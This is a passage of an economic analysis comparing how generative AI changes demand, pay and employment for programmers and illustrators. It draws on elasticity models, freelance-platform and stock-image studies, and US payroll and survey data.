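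*Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which studies suspicion in online book reviews, notes that this happened even when participants already suspected AI. An illustrator who discloses AI use is therefore certain to lose some trust, but risks losing a great deal by hiding it and being found out. Many people will still be tempted to hide it when clients can't tell AI work from human work.

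Concealment also harms artists who never use AI, because audiences start to suspect everyone. An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that people online now look at art "less to enjoy it" than to work out whether it came from AI. Another artist, who had seen colleagues falsely accused, now records most of the creation process as proof and isn't paid for the time this takes.

Where most pictures are made by humans, most accusations of AI use could be false. Suppose AI made 100 of the 1,000 pictures on a site, and a viewer identifies both kinds correctly 60 per cent of the time, the median score in the blog test. The viewer will label 60 of the AI pictures and 360 of the human ones as AI work, so about 86 per cent of those labels will be wrong. People presumably accuse others in public only when they feel surer than this, but they can still be wrong.

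Programmers seldom face this problem. Their employer usually wants them to use AI, and a colleague who suspects that a coding agent wrote a function can run the tests to check that it works. The exception is projects that ban AI code, where maintainers cannot reliably detect it and depend on contributors' honesty.

### Selling work as human-made

Some artists hope that a flood of AI pictures will make human work more valuable. An experiment in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* partly supports this. People attributed more creative value to a picture labelled as human-made when they compared it with AI-labelled pictures than when they compared it with others labelled as human-made. PYMNTS reports that brands selling clothes, baby products, cookware and cosmetics now use human-made content to stand out. An illustrator and printer told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI had "just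 brought me more customers".

How much extra a commercial client will pay for human work depends on what using AI would cost it. The publisher in the earlier invented example could commission a cover for £350. With a 20 per cent risk of rejection, the AI cover would cost £485 in all, so the illustrator could charge up to £135 more before the publisher preferred AI. With a 10 per cent risk, the AI cover would cost £285, and the illustrator would have to charge £65 less than now to match it. If readers actively wanted human art, the publisher's sales could also rise, and it would then be willing to pay a higher fee. But participants in the experiments with stories and games showed no willingness to pay more for human work.

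The premium is likely to be highest when the customer wants a connection with a particular artist. Someone who buys a signed print at a convention can talk to the person who drew it, and may value the print partly for that reason. An insurance company that needs forty flat figures for a leaflet has no use for that connection. It might pay the premium to avoid complaints, but few readers will ask where the figures came from if they look like everyone else's.

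A human-made label is worth paying for only if buyers believe it. Artists can film themselves at work, show sketches or draw in public, and established artists can rely on a reputation they would not want to lose. Beginners have less work to show and less reputation at risk, so their promise is less convincing. If they work in a commercial style, their pictures also look the most like a generator's.

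## What cheaper code and cheaper pictures do to demand for workers

A publisher that accepts AI pictures may still hire illustrators, and may hire more of them if they use AI to work faster and charge less. Each order then takes fewer hours of human work, but customers may place more orders. Which effect is larger depends mainly on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent.

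### The basic result

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out the arithmetic for cloth, and it applies equally to code and pictures. Suppose each worker produces A times as much as before, and competition pushes the price down in proportion, to 1/A of its old level. If the elasticity is e, customers buy A^e times as much. Dividing by the extra output per worker gives

employment after ÷ employment before = A^e ÷ A = A^(e−1).

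If AI doubles each worker's output, employment falls by 29 per cent when e is 0.5, stays the same when e is 1, and rises by 41 per cent when e is 1.5. Wages are the only cost in this model, so employment grows whenever customers' total spending grows.

The result assumes that sellers compete and that wages and e stay the same. Without competition, a software company could keep its old price and take the saving as profit. Its customers would buy no more than before, so it would need half the programmers. The formula also compares two settled states, and del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, note that such models struggle with the period in between, when workers may be unemployed or have the wrong skills. They add that customers may spend their savings in other industries, which creates jobs but not necessarily for the same people. For example, a publisher that saves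 on covers might hire another editor.

The elasticity of demand can change a lot over time. People buy cloth first for clothes, which they value highly, and for curtains only once it is cheap. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Bessen's rough estimates put the elasticity at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995, by which time people had about as much cotton cloth as they wanted. Demand for steel and cars followed the same pattern. Programming jobs could therefore increase over the next few years and still decline later.

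### Orders that need no worker

The formula also assumes that every order still needs a person. If AI can complete a share s of orders alone, the result becomes

A^(e−1) × (1 − s).

Cheaper output helps workers only while they still take part in making it. If output per worker doubles (A = 2) and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5 (e = 1.5), employment rises by 41 per cent, but that gain disappears once the share of output made without workers (s) reaches about 29 per cent. If e is 0.5, employment would fall to half its original level at the same share.

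Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had largely disappeared because of automation by 2010. But an occupation can survive and still lose a large share of its orders. That share is probably higher for illustrators than for programmers, because a single picture is easier to finish and check than software. It is also likely to rise with A, because better AI both speeds up workers and finishes more orders without them.

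### Is demand for software elastic?

Cheaper code could increase demand for programming, mainly because a lot of useful software doesn't exist yet because it costs too much. Suppose the online shop would like ten small tools, such as a daily list of late parcels. At £8,000 each, only two are worth buying. At £4,000, seven are. Each tool now takes half the work, so the shop buys 75 per cent more programming work than before. Many small firms have never hired a programmer because they couldn't afford one. Crane and Soto think a large rise in demand for coding is more likely in the long run than the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

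Output has grown. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that code uploads to GitHub were 80 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier; growth had previously averaged 15 per cent a year. New apps have increased too. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) counts 557,000 new submissions to Apple's App Store in 2025, up 24 per cent but well below the 2016 peak of over a million. Tilley (2026) cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing growth of 84 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

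However, people aren't using many more apps. Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* that new releases doubled in the first half of the year while downloads rose by 2 per cent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that total use of newly launched apps had not increased in any of the four app marketplaces they examined.

This is weaker evidence of inelastic demand than it looks. Many apps were already free, so cheaper programming could not lower their price, and people's time limits how many they download. Demirer and colleagues also point out that their data leave out software that companies buy or build for internal use, which would include the shop's seven tools.

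Evidence on whether businesses are building software instead of buying it is mixed. In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Yet purchased packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 per cent of US software investment between 2022 and 2025, while software built in-house fell from 14.0 to 13.3 per cent. National accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would not show an increase if a team built twice as much for the same salaries.

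Even if customers switch from buying software to building it, programmers won't necessarily lose work overall. A software company spreads the cost of one product over many customers. If a hundred of those customers each build their own version, somebody has to specify, check and maintain a hundred programs instead of one.

### Is demand for pictures limited?

A magazine with space for 30 illustrations an issue doesn't need 60 when the price halves. It might replace three photographs with drawings and buy 33, which is 10 per cent more pictures but 45 per cent less work for illustrators. An advertiser that spends most of its budget on showing an advertisement can't show it much more often when the picture gets cheaper. Readers' attention is also limited.

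Some demand for pictures seems to be much more elastic. If the changes that Zhang, Yuan and Xiong report for anime commissions are in logarithms, dividing the rise in orders by the fall in price gives an elasticity of about 1.9. This estimate mostly reflects cheap personal orders, so it is weak evidence of what publishers would do if their illustrators charged half as much. Customers may also have ordered more because AI made delivery faster, which would make 1.9 too high.

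Cheap pictures can also create new uses. A novelist could illustrate every chapter, and a shop could show the same tent on a beach to one customer and on a mountain to another. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel finding that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025. Those books need covers, but someone who generated most of a book's text is unlikely to pay an illustrator £350 for one, or even £175. Many of the new uses make sense only if pictures cost almost nothing, so they increase the number of pictures and the share that AI makes alone without bringing illustrators more commissions.

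Demand for programming is therefore probably more elastic than demand for commercial illustration. However, of the elasticities given here, only the one for anime portraits comes from data on either trade.

### Programmers who make pictures, artists who make apps

AI also lets people in each trade do the other's work. The programmer behind the ferryman game can generate the character portraits without hiring an artist. An artist with an idea for an app that teaches perspective can ask a coding agent to build it.

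Suppose an artist uses generative AI to build an app that would have taken £30,000 of programming, and a programmer uses it to make three portraits that might have cost £600. The artist would almost certainly have given up the idea rather than pay that much, so no programmer has lost a commission. The programmer could well have paid for the portraits, so an illustrator may have lost one. The programmer can also see whether the portraits are good enough, but the artist can't see whether the app exposes its users' passwords. If the app succeeds, the artist may eventually have to hire a programmer to make it safe.

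Most newcomers to programming come from neither software engineering nor commercial art. Crane and Soto expect that people in other occupations may begin to do coding tasks with AI. Malo and colleagues list what these people have to pay for besides the first version, including checking, moving data, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. Coding agents may reduce the cost of the first version without reducing the others. The open-source Craft suite shows how much work can remain after a first version. In 12 days of public development, its contributors and their agents produced 12 applications modelled on programs such as Photoshop and Word, with 2.6 million lines of code. By the project's own ratings, the typical application was half ready for real work.

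Experts in other fields sometimes have an advantage over programmers in checking code. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised a coding agent and spotted an invalid calculation that had passed its numerical tests. A programmer who knew no physics might have missed it.

The numbers of outsiders entering programming and illustration are hard to compare. GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, more than double its usual number, but a new account isn't equivalent to a generated picture. Outsiders probably take a larger share of paid work from illustrators than from programmers, because their pictures are more often good enough to use as they are than their code is, and more often replace something they could have afforded to commission. Software developers also far outnumber illustrators, so if the same proportion of each group tried the other's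 work, more people would enter illustration than programming.

### Whether AI takes the expert work or the routine work

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over as well as how many. If it takes over the routine tasks, fewer people can do the harder work that remains, so pay rises and employment falls. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and pay falls.

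Over about four decades, computers made the work of some American clerks more expert and the work of others less so. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with the difficult cases, and their wages rose by 39 per cent while their employment fell by 32 per cent. Inventory systems took over tracking and price calculations, so inventory clerks were left mostly to count and stock goods. Their wages fell by 13 per cent and their employment rose by 175 per cent. Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, wages rose by 18 per cent when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation. Autor and Thompson measured expertise indirectly, by how specialised the vocabulary was in each task's description.

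AI can have opposite effects on senior and junior software engineers. Autor and Thompson write that it removes routine code and simple debugging from a senior engineer's work and leaves design and hard problems, so senior pay will probably rise. Writing working code was the expert part of a junior engineer's work, so Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall. They think the number of entry-level jobs might grow, however, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field. That growth has not appeared so far. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* describes a fall in employment among young developers since 2022, which may have causes besides AI.

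An established illustrator who lets AI fill in flat colours and prepare files for the printer has more time for ideas and composition, and is in much the same position as the senior engineer. But if AI does the drawing and painting, and a person only chooses a picture and corrects mistakes such as malformed hands, a marketing assistant can do the job, and the fee will fall towards a marketing assistant's pay.

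Both trades also need a way to train beginners once AI does the simple work. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships or similar arrangements to develop if experienced workers are valuable enough. A software company has a reason to train engineers because it can hope to keep them for several years, but a publisher that buys one cover has no such reason to train the illustrator.

### When the worst step limits the whole

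In Gans and Goldfarb's model, task qualities multiply, so better AI can also make the remaining human task more valuable. Suppose AI paints the picture of a snail carrying a piggy bank and the illustrator supplies the idea. Improving the idea's quality from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.10 to the picture's value if the painting's quality is 0.5, and 0.18 if it is 0.9. An engineer who decides how the shop's refunds should work gains in the same way when the code behind them improves.

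Demirer and colleagues have evidence of such limits in software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer a year earlier. Using autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent raised the number of recorded code changes by 180 per cent. The number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and the number of releases by 30 per cent. Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release the code, and more code is a poor substitute for that effort. With the values they estimate, the standard formula for this kind of production is

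growth of one stage = (0.75 × X^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where X is the growth of the stage before it and human effort stays the same. If the earlier stage doubles its output, the next one produces 43 per cent more. If the earlier stage became infinitely productive, the next would produce only 59 per cent more.

Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and fitted it to autocomplete, the oldest of the tools. Newer agents also do some of the later work, so the limit is already weakening, but it still affects which value of A belongs in the employment formula. An engineer who writes code five times as fast and releases 30 per cent more software has an A closer to 1.3 than to 5. Employment would then rise by 14 per cent with an elasticity of 1.5, or fall by 12 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5. Both changes are much smaller than an A of 5 would produce.

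The human step keeps its value only while the employer requires it. The software company in He and colleagues' study responded to a shortage of reviewers partly by having people review a smaller share of its code changes. A magazine could similarly stop paying for ideas and print a generated picture of coins in a jar. Gans adds that once full automation is a credible alternative, the effect on wages is hard to predict, because the worker contributes more but the employer has less need to pay for that contribution.

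### A few stars and many willing beginners

Illustration paid most people poorly before AI, partly because the most popular artists can serve a huge audience. An illustrator draws a cover once, whether the book sells 500 copies or 500,000. Suppose a publisher expects to sell 20,000 copies at a profit of £3 each, and a well-known illustrator's cover would raise sales by 5 per cent. The extra 1,000 copies are worth £3,000, so the publisher could pay that illustrator up to £3,350 when others get £350. Economists use the term "superstar market" for one in which small differences in appeal produce large differences in pay, like the nearly tenfold gap in this example.

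Many people will accept low pay to draw for a living, some because they enjoy the work and some because they hope to become stars. More of them take commissions when demand for illustration rises, which keeps fees down, and many carry on for less money when demand falls. Gans notes that workers sometimes put extra effort into tasks they enjoy, so a job can take more hours than pay records show. For a freelancer on a fixed fee, those extra hours are unpaid.

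AI adds people who can't draw to this supply, and they compete mainly for the ordinary commissions that support artists who aren't famous. Illustrators can't live on very low fees, but such fees give them a little protection, since a client who replaces a £60 drawing saves at most £60 and may not think that worth the trouble of choosing and correcting a picture.

Programmers who sell their own apps also face a superstar market. But most programmers work for an employer that needs its own software. A shop, for example, needs its own refund page and can't use another shop's, however good it is. These programmers also receive a salary whether or not the product becomes popular.

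## Evidence from freelance platforms and stock-image markets

Online freelance marketplaces allow the most direct comparison of the two trades, because programmers and artists sell their work there under the same rules. On Upwork, one of the largest, a client posts a job with a fixed budget or an hourly rate, freelancers bid for it, and the client picks one. Each post has a date and a category, and the platform records who won the contract and what they earned. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou explain in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that these records are useful for measuring AI's early effects because freelancers often finish several projects a month and a client who no longer needs them can stop posting, whereas a salaried job bundles many tasks and its contract changes slowly.

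Freelance platforms leave out salaried work, which is most of programming but a much smaller part of commercial art. The programming jobs on these platforms are small, averaging about $345 on one large site, so they include few projects like the online shop's new order system. The platforms also leave out illustrators who get their work through agents or old clients. If a client starts hiring the same freelancer privately, the platform's records show a lost customer even though the freelancer has kept the client.

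### The first year after ChatGPT

The earliest studies cover AI systems that are long out of date, but they show how quickly some clients stopped posting jobs. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily automate had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for manual-intensive work. After image generators appeared, posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent. The study used 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

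The 21 per cent fall combines coding with writing, so it is not evidence that programmers lost slightly more than artists. The automation-prone jobs that remained were more complex and better paid, which suggests that the simplest ones went first. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu also found steeper falls in the kinds of work that the public most associated with ChatGPT, judging by Google searches. That makes a general slump in hiring a less likely explanation.

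Hui, Reshef and Zhou tracked individual freelancers on Upwork rather than counting job posts. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who offered copyediting, proofreading and similar services won about 2 per cent fewer new contracts a month and earned about 5 per cent less, relative to the trend in less exposed work. Freelancers in image work had losses of the same size after the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E 2 were released in 2022. Earnings fell more than the number of contracts, which implies that the average contract was also worth about 3 per cent less. The records cover only six to eight months after each release, and the losses were still growing at the end of that period.

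The best early evidence on programming comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*. They used every post, bid and transaction on a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023. Software sorted the jobs into small markets by their descriptions, and the researchers compared markets exposed to language models with markets that were not. In the exposed markets, demand fell by a larger percentage than the number of freelancers, so the average job attracted more bids.

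Competition increased most in programming, because freelancers who already used the platform for other work had begun bidding for programming jobs. ChatGPT made these jobs easier to do, and they paid an average of $345, compared with $239 for other jobs. Liu and colleagues found that the people who moved were mainly those with high ratings and high earnings per bid, and that they benefited from moving. Programmers on the platform therefore faced more capable rivals while they were losing customers. Most newcomers to illustration, by contrast, are probably clients who make pictures for themselves and so don't appear among a platform's bidders.

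### Why the estimates for pictures differ

Job posts fell by 17 per cent and contracts by 2 per cent, while orders for Chinese anime commissions more than doubled. These results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Suppose clients post 1,000 picture jobs a month and hire somebody for 500 of them. If 170 clients who would never have hired anyone use an image generator instead of posting a job, posts fall by 17 per cent but contracts don't fall. The anime study counted completed orders, and the growth came from cheap personal ones.

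The choice of comparison group also affects the result. Hui, Reshef and Zhou compared designers with freelancers in fields such as video editing, data entry and administrative services, where they expected early AI tools to have little effect. If AI had cost video editors 3 per cent of their contracts and designers 5 per cent, this method would have shown designers losing only 2 percentage points. This was a minor concern in 2022, but few kinds of online work are now unaffected by AI. Most of the recent figures from the platforms have no comparison group.

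The image generators of 2022 also made more obvious mistakes than later ones, so a study that ends sooner after their release should find a smaller effect. Platform categories such as "image creation" and "design" are broad and can include logos, banners and photo editing. None of these studies isolates book illustration or concept art, and a client who generates a banner may still commission a book cover. The early evidence supports a loss, perhaps modest, of freelance image work in general, but it can't show how much of that loss fell on illustrators.

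### Which freelancers lost

Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers with the best records lost more contracts and earnings than others in the same occupation. They suggest that AI helped weaker freelancers produce work close to the standard of the best, so clients saw less reason to pay extra.

Research covering a much longer period supports this. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA of 49,610 Upwork freelancers and nearly 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 per cent in the categories most exposed to language models. After ChatGPT's release, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. Clients were apparently treating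 freelancers as more interchangeable, much as buyers of a commercial style always have.

Expertise has lost value in some skills but not all. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market* separates skills that AI can replace from skills that it complements. Demand shifts away from experts in the first group and may shift towards them in the second. By that distinction, an experienced illustrator who sells polished fantasy portraits is at greater risk than one who sells ideas, and an experienced programmer who sells standard web pages is at greater risk than one who connects AI to a company's old software.

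Entry-level posts on Upwork are also falling, and faster than posts overall. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platform data, cites the data firm Vollna's count of 75,268 entry-level posts in the first half of 2026, down from 106,485. That is a fall of 29.3 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for all posts. Clients choose the experience level themselves, so part of the fall may come from clients asking for more experience for the same jobs.

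The losses among beginners and among top-rated freelancers are compatible because they can happen in different ways. A café owner who used to pay a beginner $80 for a menu drawing can now generate one instead of posting the job. A publisher that still hires illustrators may decide that a cheaper one who uses AI is good enough, so a top-rated illustrator loses the contract or has to charge less.

Small contracts have declined most. Huxiu reports that Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was clearly reducing activity in contracts of $500 or less. At Fiverr, a rival platform, the number of active buyers fell by 21.9 per cent in a year, while the number of clients completing projects worth $1,000 or more rose by 13 per cent. Many illustrators depend on the small commissions that are disappearing. Much freelance programming is also done on small contracts, judging by the $345 average, but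 salaried programmers mostly work on larger projects.

### New work that mentions AI

AI also creates freelance jobs, more of them for programmers than for designers. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025) collected more than 1.8 million posts from Freelancer.com between January 2022 and April 2024. Of the 959,591 posted after ChatGPT's release, 1.7 per cent mentioned generative AI. About 69 per cent of these had a software tag, 37 per cent had a design or media tag, and some had both.

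About half the jobs involving ChatGPT asked someone to build it into software, and about a quarter asked for human-like content. The first kind of job exists because AI is software, and a business that wants to use it may need a programmer to connect it to its other systems. Illustrators have no equivalent source of work, since installing an image generator doesn't require someone who can draw.

The new AI-related posts had a median minimum budget 42 per cent higher than that of other posts and drew nearly twice as many bids, but there were few of them. Zhu and colleagues' trend lines imply that between ChatGPT's release and April 2024, the daily number of AI-related posts rose by about 15, while the daily number of all other posts fell by about 600. AI may not have caused the whole decline, but the new AI work on this site replaced only about one in 40 of the lost posts.

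Zhu and colleagues put ChatGPT's effect much higher, at about 750 extra AI-related posts a day. The site averaged only about 29 such posts a day after the release, so this can't be a literal count. The estimate compares a tiny category with a far larger one that was shrinking, so it mostly measures the shrinkage. Their simpler comparison, in which the daily number of AI-related posts rose by 89 per cent, is more believable.

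Their search for posts that forbade AI found only 135, or about one in 7,000, whereas the clients and employers in Jiang and colleagues' survey often discouraged its use. The search looked only for a few phrases such as "not use ChatGPT", so it will have missed clients who objected in other words or didn't think to mention it. Still, people who hire strangers online for small jobs may care less about AI than publishers do.

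### The platforms in 2026

In early 2025, Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* called substitution by AI real but "limited and transitional". A year later, the company lowered its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. The new forecast assumes "a heightened pace of AI-related automation". But changes to Google search were also sending fewer new clients to the site, so a fall in Upwork's posts is partly due to its reduced visibility.

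Raw counts of job posts are hard to interpret because they depend partly on how many clients find the site. According to Huxiu, Vollna found fewer posts in 11 of Upwork's 12 main categories in 2025, with writing down 32 per cent, IT and networking down 27 per cent and translation down 20 per cent. IT and networking covers much besides programming. Chin and colleagues measure web development's share of posts, which had fallen by two percentage points by the first half of 2026. This measure is narrower and less sensitive to the number of clients.

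The newest large report is OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, produced with Upwork and published on 10 November 2026. It describes demand shifting between services, clients asking for new combinations of skills, and larger budgets for AI-related projects. OpenAI sells AI systems and Upwork earns money when clients hire people, so both companies benefit if readers believe that AI brings freelancers new work. This may have influenced which figures they emphasised, though it is no reason to doubt the figures themselves.

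The larger budgets in AI-related posts seem to pay mainly for more work. Fixed budgets were about 50 per cent larger in these posts, but the hourly rates offered were only 1.5 per cent higher than in other posts of the same kind and month, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Freelancers on hourly AI-related contracts worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. The data, which run to April 2026, compare AI-related posts with other posts, so they can't show how many ordinary jobs AI removed.

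In creative work, AI has increased the number of contracts and reduced what each one pays. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13 per cent, which implies that total earnings rose by about 65 per cent. Earnings per contract could have fallen because rates dropped or because the jobs were smaller. The growth benefits people who make pictures or videos with AI, but illustrators who draw by hand gain nothing from it and may have lost some clients to them.

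### When a stock-image site let AI in

Freelance platforms have no record of clients who generate a picture instead of posting a job. Stock-image sites, which sell licences for ready-made pictures such as photographs and illustrations, record what buyers choose when AI and human-made pictures are sold side by side. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest of these sites, with almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the creator receives 33 per cent of the net price of each licence.

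In December 2022 the site began to accept AI images as long as sellers labelled them. It kept AI images out of markets for pictures that involve brand names because of legal concerns. Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a market and compared the markets that opened to AI with the brand-name markets that stayed closed. The site charged the same price for all images before and after the change, so AI sellers couldn't attract customers by charging less.

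| Monthly measure in the markets open to AI | Estimated effect of admitting AI |
|---|---|
| Active sellers | up 88% (about 940) |
| Sellers of non-AI images | down about 23% (about 230) |
| New images | up 78% (about 4,900) |
| New non-AI images | down by about 800 |
| Variety of images | up 28–35% |
| Total sales | up 39% |
| Sales of non-AI images | down substantially |

Buyers knew which images came from AI and still chose many of them. Image quality, measured by a computer's prediction of how well each image would sell, rose by about 2 per cent. Part of that increase came from the non-AI images, which suggests that the artists who left were mostly those whose images were less likely to sell.

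AI images can benefit buyers even when prices stay the same, because they make it easier to find a picture that fits. Suppose 100 buyers a month search for a heron beside a canal lock and find ten pictures, all made by people. Forty buy one, and the rest find nothing suitable. After AI sellers add 30 pictures, 56 buyers make a purchase, with 30 choosing an AI picture and 26 a human-made one. Sixteen more buyers now find a suitable picture, and some of the others find a better one than before, but the human artists lose 14 of their 40 sales.

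AI sellers don't necessarily do well either. Goldberg and Lam found 39 per cent more sales but 88 per cent more sellers, so the average seller made about 26 per cent fewer sales. Each picture was also less likely to sell. AI sellers can make up for this by uploading more pictures at almost no cost, but photographers can't, because they have to find real subjects.

AI took over most completely in niche markets, where almost all new images came to be made with AI, even though generators have fewer examples of unusual subjects to learn from. A niche picture earns little for a person who spends a day painting or photographing it, but AI makes it worthwhile to supply one that will sell only twice. Sales also grew proportionally most in these markets, so many of their buyers had presumably gone without before. Being the only person to draw a rare subject, such as canal herons, therefore gives an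 illustrator little protection, though a recognisable style may give more.

Non-AI production fell considerably more in markets for pictures without people than in markets for pictures of people. The site requires written permission from anyone recognisable in a picture, and Goldberg and Lam think this helped distinguish human-made pictures from AI ones.

The brand-name markets are a better comparison group than most studies of AI have, but an imperfect one. Artists who could no longer sell pictures of herons might have started drawing branded trainers, which would have raised production in the closed markets and made the fall in the open ones look larger than it was. Because prices were fixed, the study also can't measure AI's effect on fees, which matter as much to illustrators on commission as the number of orders. Stock pictures are the most conventional part of the trade, so sellers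 of commissioned work probably lost less to the generators of the time.

For programmers, the closest equivalent to the stock-image market is the app store, where a large increase in new apps led to little additional use. A generated picture can be useful to one journalist for one article, but an app succeeds only if people install it and keep using it.

### Whether artists lost more than programmers

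These markets don't show that artists lost a larger share of their orders than programmers did. The early falls in job posts were similar, and clients in both trades now hire people to repair AI output. Huxiu cites Upwork research from August 2026 that found posts asking a person to correct or finish AI work had reached 8.3 times their 2023 level in software development and 7.9 times in design and creative work.

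Pay gives more reason to think that artists are doing worse. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports Upwork figures showing that freelancers who use coding for at least a quarter of their work were earning 11 per cent more for the same jobs in June 2025 than in November 2022. Demand for repetitive coding had dipped, however. US consumer prices rose by roughly 8 per cent in that time, so the real gain was about 3 per cent. Huxiu reports that in design and creative work, the typical upper limit on hourly pay in posts for experts fell by about $5 between 2024 and 2025. Posted budgets aren't earnings, and the two figures cover different years, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

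Programmers and illustrators differ more clearly in how their losses happen. Freelance programmers face more bidders for each job, but they also gain new customers who want AI built into their software. Illustrators and photographers compete with finished AI pictures that buyers can license immediately, and most of the new jobs AI creates require skills they lack.

The same percentage fall in freelance orders would also affect artists much more than software developers, because 58 per cent of artists are self-employed, compared with 3 per cent of developers. Assuming everyone does an equal amount of work, a 20 per cent fall in orders to self-employed people, with nothing else changed, would reduce artists' total work by about 12 per cent and developers' by about 0.6 per cent. The developers' figure could be too low, because many salaried developers work for contractors whose clients can cut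 orders too.

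## Evidence from employment, pay and surveys of workers

Data from freelance platforms leave out the salaried jobs that most programmers hold. In the United States, two other sources cover those jobs: a government household survey that counts the people in each occupation, and company payroll records that also give each worker's age. Illustrators are harder to track because many are self-employed. Their lost commissions don't appear on any payroll, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of illustrators.

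### Slower growth in programming jobs

Crane and Soto used the household survey to test whether the number of coders grew more slowly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An official database rates the importance of programming to each occupation from 1 to 5, and they counted as coders everyone in occupations that score above about 2.76, plus software developers. This group makes up about 3.7 per cent of US employment. It includes database administrators, web developers and some physicists, but not managers of computer departments.

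Before ChatGPT's release, the number of coders grew by about 4.9 per cent a year, compared with 1.3 per cent for all private employment. Since then, it has grown by about 1 per cent a year. In the industries where coders are more than a tenth of the workforce, growth fell from about 6 per cent a year to roughly zero.

Part of this slowdown could have nothing to do with AI. If software companies stop expanding, they hire fewer coders, but also fewer accountants and receptionists. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how fast coding jobs would have grown if coders had simply kept pace with everyone else in their industries:

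expected growth = sum over all industries of (industry's share of coders × growth of its other jobs).

Suppose 60 per cent of coders work for software contractors and 40 per cent for banks. If the contractors' other jobs grow by 5 per cent and the banks' by 1 per cent, coding jobs should grow by 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 per cent. If coding jobs grow by only 1 per cent, the 2.4-point shortfall must come from something that affects coders in particular.

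By this measure, coders were already falling behind their industries by about 1 per cent a year before ChatGPT. Afterwards, their growth was about 3 percentage points a year lower than before. Crane and Soto repeated the test on the occupations least exposed to AI and found no clear change in their main sample.

A loss of 3 per cent a year over three years, from about 5.8 million coders, comes to roughly 500,000 coding jobs that would otherwise have existed. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy as a whole. Many of the people who would have held those jobs presumably found other work, and some may use their coding skills in occupations the definition of coders excludes.

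The timing only loosely fits an effect of AI. The gap between actual and expected employment did not widen significantly until mid-2024. That delay is plausible if employers waited to see how good the models became, but a formal test for sudden changes in the trend identifies June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test fails to separate the end of the pandemic from the arrival of AI. When they halved or doubled the size of the coder group, most estimates stayed negative, but many were no longer statistically significant.

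A change in US tax law may also explain part of the slowdown. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for research spending, which normally includes developers' salaries, over several years. This made developers more expensive to hire in the same year that ChatGPT appeared. The tax change is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the slowdown also occurred in industries with few coders, where the change probably mattered less.

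### Developers in their early twenties

The household survey has too few respondents to show what happened to young coders. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records instead. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and software developers are in the most exposed group.

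Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

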